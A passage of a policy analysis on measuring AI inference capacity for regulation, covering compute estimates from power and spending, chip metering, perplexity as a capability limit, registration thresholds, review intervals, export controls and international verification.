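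China also publishes a total for its AI computing power. Xinhua's Korean-language article *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) puts it at 2,185 exaFLOP/s (billion billion operations per second) at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. The article doesn't give the number format, but at 16 bits the total would equal about 2.2 million H100s. That is close to the 2.3 million implied by the earlier estimates for Chinese firms' chips, excluding the 30 percent in overseas centres.

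Over the same year, daily tokens rose about 17-fold and computing power 2.8-fold, so each unit of computing power processed six times as many tokens. Higher utilisation can explain little of this increase. Xinhua reports that the country's computing facilities have a utilisation rate of 71.4 percent, so the rate a year earlier would need to have been about 12 percent to explain all of it. Smaller models, better software and repeated input are more likely causes, and only the first two mean that the same chips complete more work.

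The 16-megawatt site shows how much repeated input can affect capacity. Its GB300s could send about 54,000 replies per second to short requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but about 3,500 per second to long requests with 128,000 tokens of input.

| | Short requests | Long requests, 99% cached |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per second | 54,000 | 3,500 |
| All tokens per second | 486 million | 455 million |
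| Tokens per second without cached input | 486 million | 8 million |

Total tokens are almost the same in both columns, although one workload produces 15 times as many replies. Leaving out cached input makes the totals differ by a factor of 60. That overstates the difference in work, because the chips still read the whole cache from memory for each token they write.

A token report can be informative if the operator lists new input, cached input and output tokens separately for each model. An analyst can then estimate the chip time each kind of token takes and add up chip time instead of tokens.

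### Estimating use from outside

Analysts outside the companies mostly estimate computing capacity from electricity and financial data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Its median estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. For Google DeepMind, the median is 1.58 million, with a wider interval of 1.0 million to 2.5 million because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses.

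The basic calculation multiplies power by the amount of computing power that each megawatt supports:

H100-equivalents = megawatts of computing equipment × H100-equivalents per megawatt

The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1,377 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest powered Nvidia and Google chips, at about 977. The weighted average is 865 per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

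Epoch AI repeated the estimate for OpenAI using reported cloud spending and rental prices. This gave 1.64 million for the end of 2025, within 6 percent of the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave 506,000 and 384,000. Power is the better basis here because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, while an annual spending total has to be converted into a year-end rate.

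The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI may have been biased about a competitor. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap.

Sales records need a correction for chips that aren't running yet. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

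To estimate inference capacity from total computing power, an analyst also has to know how much of that power serves users. Epoch AI says OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, which leaves about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference. At the AA-AgentPerf rates, that could run about 1.2 million coding agents if the chips were all H200s, or about 20 million if they were all GB300s, counting each GB300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does for Blackwell chips. OpenAI has a mixture, so the actual number is somewhere in between, but this range is far wider than the uncertainty in the original total. Epoch AI's method already estimates the mix of chip generations, and for inference that mix is at least as important as the total.

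### Reports from cloud providers and developers

Cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with what network connections, because they need this for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring now. Their main weakness is incomplete coverage, since they leave out companies that run their own chips and no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

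A reporting rule has to specify who reports which chips. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, so its chips would count as xAI's under a rule based on ownership and as Anthropic's under one based on use. Chips that serve models sold through another company's cloud are harder to assign. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 include the chips Amazon and Google used to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic paid for them, but exclude the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, because OpenAI didn't pay for them. Epoch AI thinks such choices could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent. Assigning each chip to whoever decides what it runs would avoid double counting and would suit a rule about what an actor could do in an emergency.

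Voluntary disclosure won't fill the gaps. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 40 percent had no usable public information about the chips used to train them, and information about inference was just as scarce.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a model documentation form with an entry for inference, as part of a model's energy use. The developer reports the number of operations for a benchmark task, such as generating a set number of tokens, and describes the task and the hardware. For Kimi K2.6, generating 100,000 tokens would take about 6.4 × 10^15 operations, excluding attention. This figure helps to estimate the computation per token but doesn't show how many tokens the developer serves, so regulators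 would have to combine it with a report of chip-hours or tokens.

### Metering and other technical checks

Ansari's two taxonomies from 2026 assess how far technology could check such reports. The April taxonomy covers hardware, and the September one covers how models are run. Each rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

Several of the hardware methods could help measure inference. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests on ten types of model, and a regulator could use it to separate chips used for training from the rest. But suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5 percent of training runs and 5 percent of other jobs. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so an inspector would still have to check each flagged job.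 Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to disguise their work.

Electricity meter readings can reveal a large computing site, but not whether it is used for AI, climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

A meter on the chip would be more direct. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but its designers meant them for finding faults. Someone with access to the chip's low-level software can also access the counters. Some proposals would add a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, while others would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. One design uses 10,000 circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing more research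 because nobody has built a working prototype. Published estimates range from 18 months to 4 years for development, plus 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use.

The meter would also have to count both arithmetic operations and memory accesses. By the earlier formulas, a GB200 rack fully occupied with 128,000-token inputs, 99 percent of them cached, would use only about 15 percent of its peak arithmetic capacity, so a meter that counted only operations would make the rack look mostly idle.

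Methods that work on the inference service seem to use more advanced technology. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 in the September taxonomy rest on technology already in commercial production. This rating covers the technology and doesn't mean a regulator could rely on the method. The rating holds when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None of the 20 is adequate against a technically strong state that runs the models itself.

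The ratings involve judgment. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one point more cautious on the other two. The evidence also comes from four commercial vendors, so we can infer little from it about models that people run on their own computers.

### Measuring the model as well

These measures all concern how much work an operator can do, so a separate measure is still needed for which tasks its models can do at all. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise the limits as safeguards improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, from The Next Web, reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

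Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test document, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Laboratories would have to agree on the text, keep it out of training data, and convert the result to a common unit, such as predictability per character, because models divide text into tokens differently.

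Perplexity has some of the advantages of training compute. It is a single number on a continuous scale, needs no expert grading, and saturates later than a typical benchmark. Unlike a FLOP total, it also reflects improvements in data and algorithms.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own results and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 supports his objection. It did far better than GPT-4o on science questions, though the two probably had similar perplexity if o1 was built on GPT-4o. Under a limit on perplexity, developers could still add reasoning training, tools and longer answers.

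Perplexity could still serve as a warning sign, with task tests at several inference budgets as the main evidence about a model.

### Writing the rule

Drafters should start from the harm that the rule is meant to limit. Overnight surveillance, mass fraud and cyberattacks against active defenders depend on different quantities, which a phrase like "advanced computing" does not distinguish. To limit how many messages a government could read overnight, the rule should measure total tokens per second at slow reply speeds. To limit how many automated attacks someone could run at once, the number of simultaneous agents is a closer measure. A capacity limit will do little to prevent a single dangerous act that needs only a few copies of a model, so officials should test the model instead.

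The measure has to come with its workload. Fixed-length tests isolate the chip best, as SemiAnalysis notes, so they suit a rating for a type of chip. A rule about a whole site should use agent sessions if agents are the concern. A registration rule might read like this:

> An operator must register if its chips could run more than 100,000 coding agents at once. To count toward this total, each agent must run DeepSeek V4 Pro on the published test sessions, generate at least 20 tokens per second, and begin each reply within 10 seconds.

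The speed and waiting time come from the slowest service level in the first AA-AgentPerf results. If the rates in the worked example hold at that level, an operator would have to register once it had about 1,740 GB300s or 71,000 H200s. The GB300s would have a total TPP of 104 million and the H200s 1.1 billion, so a single TPP limit could match the rule for only one of these chips.

Officials then have to decide how often to review the number. If they will let the rule loosen by a factor of L, the earlier formula for an unchanged cap gives the longest interval, with g again the yearly growth in work per counted unit:

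months between reviews = 12 × ln L ÷ ln g

With threefold annual growth, a rule that may loosen by at most 50 percent needs a review every four and a half months. With annual reviews, the rule loosens threefold between them. Officials can reduce the largest error by setting the limit too tight at first. If they start at 58 percent of the intended level (1 ÷ √3), the rule is 1.7 times too strict on the first day of the year and 1.7 times too loose on the last.

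The growth rate should cover only the changes that the measure misses. A TPP limit misses better memory, software and models. A limit in agents captures better chips and software as long as someone keeps testing them, but it misses improvements in models that come after the reference model. Replacing the reference model breaks the series, so testers should run the old and new models on the same chips for a while. If every chip runs half as many agents with the new model, halving the threshold leaves the rule unchanged. If GB300s run half as many and H200s run a tenth as many, no single adjustment leaves the rule unchanged for both, and officials have to decide which chips matter more.

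An audit can compare records from different parties. Suppose an operator reports that 1,000 GB300s served 20 million output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6, on short requests without cached input. The maximum under the optimistic formulas is only 7.5 million, so the operator has left out some chips or miscounted the tokens. Electricity bills and the cloud provider's invoices would help show which. Auditors can do all this without reading users' requests, which matters because monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

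### Export control, domestic oversight and international agreements

Export rules should use only quantities that an exporter can look up before shipping a chip. To deal with chips like the H20 and H200, they would need at least TPP with conditions on memory bandwidth and memory size. A better option is for the government to test each type of chip on a few workloads and publish a conversion factor, which exporters would multiply by the number of chips. A GB300 would count as 41 H200s on AA-AgentPerf but as about 3 on slow work with long cached inputs, so the choice of workloads would attract lobbying. Vendors would argue for low factors, but they would have to explain why they advertise such large gains. The rule based on TPP and memory could apply to new chips that haven't been tested.

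For domestic oversight, a government can require companies to open their records, so it can measure use as well as capacity. Large operators could report their inference chip-hours, the types of chip they use, and the number of tokens each model processes, split into new input, cached input and output. Testing a sample of their models on a benchmark of tasks would show how much useful work those tokens represent. The number of tasks completed per day is the closest measure of deployed capability, but it depends too much on the choice of tasks to serve as a legal limit. It works better as a check on whether the thresholds still make sense.

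Parties to an international agreement can't rely on each other's logs, and Ansari found no inference-stage method that would hold up against a capable state. Declared sites, chip inventories and power are coarser measures, but inspectors can check them in person. Power alone would not be enough, since the 16-megawatt site went from 15,400 agents to 414,000 without drawing more power. Inspectors would also need to know which chips are inside and to return when the operator replaces them. Ansari argues that the hardware for such an agreement should make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because nobody can make it tamper-proof. Published estimates put widespread on-chip meters another five and a half to eight years away, so an agreement signed now would have to work without them until at least 2032.
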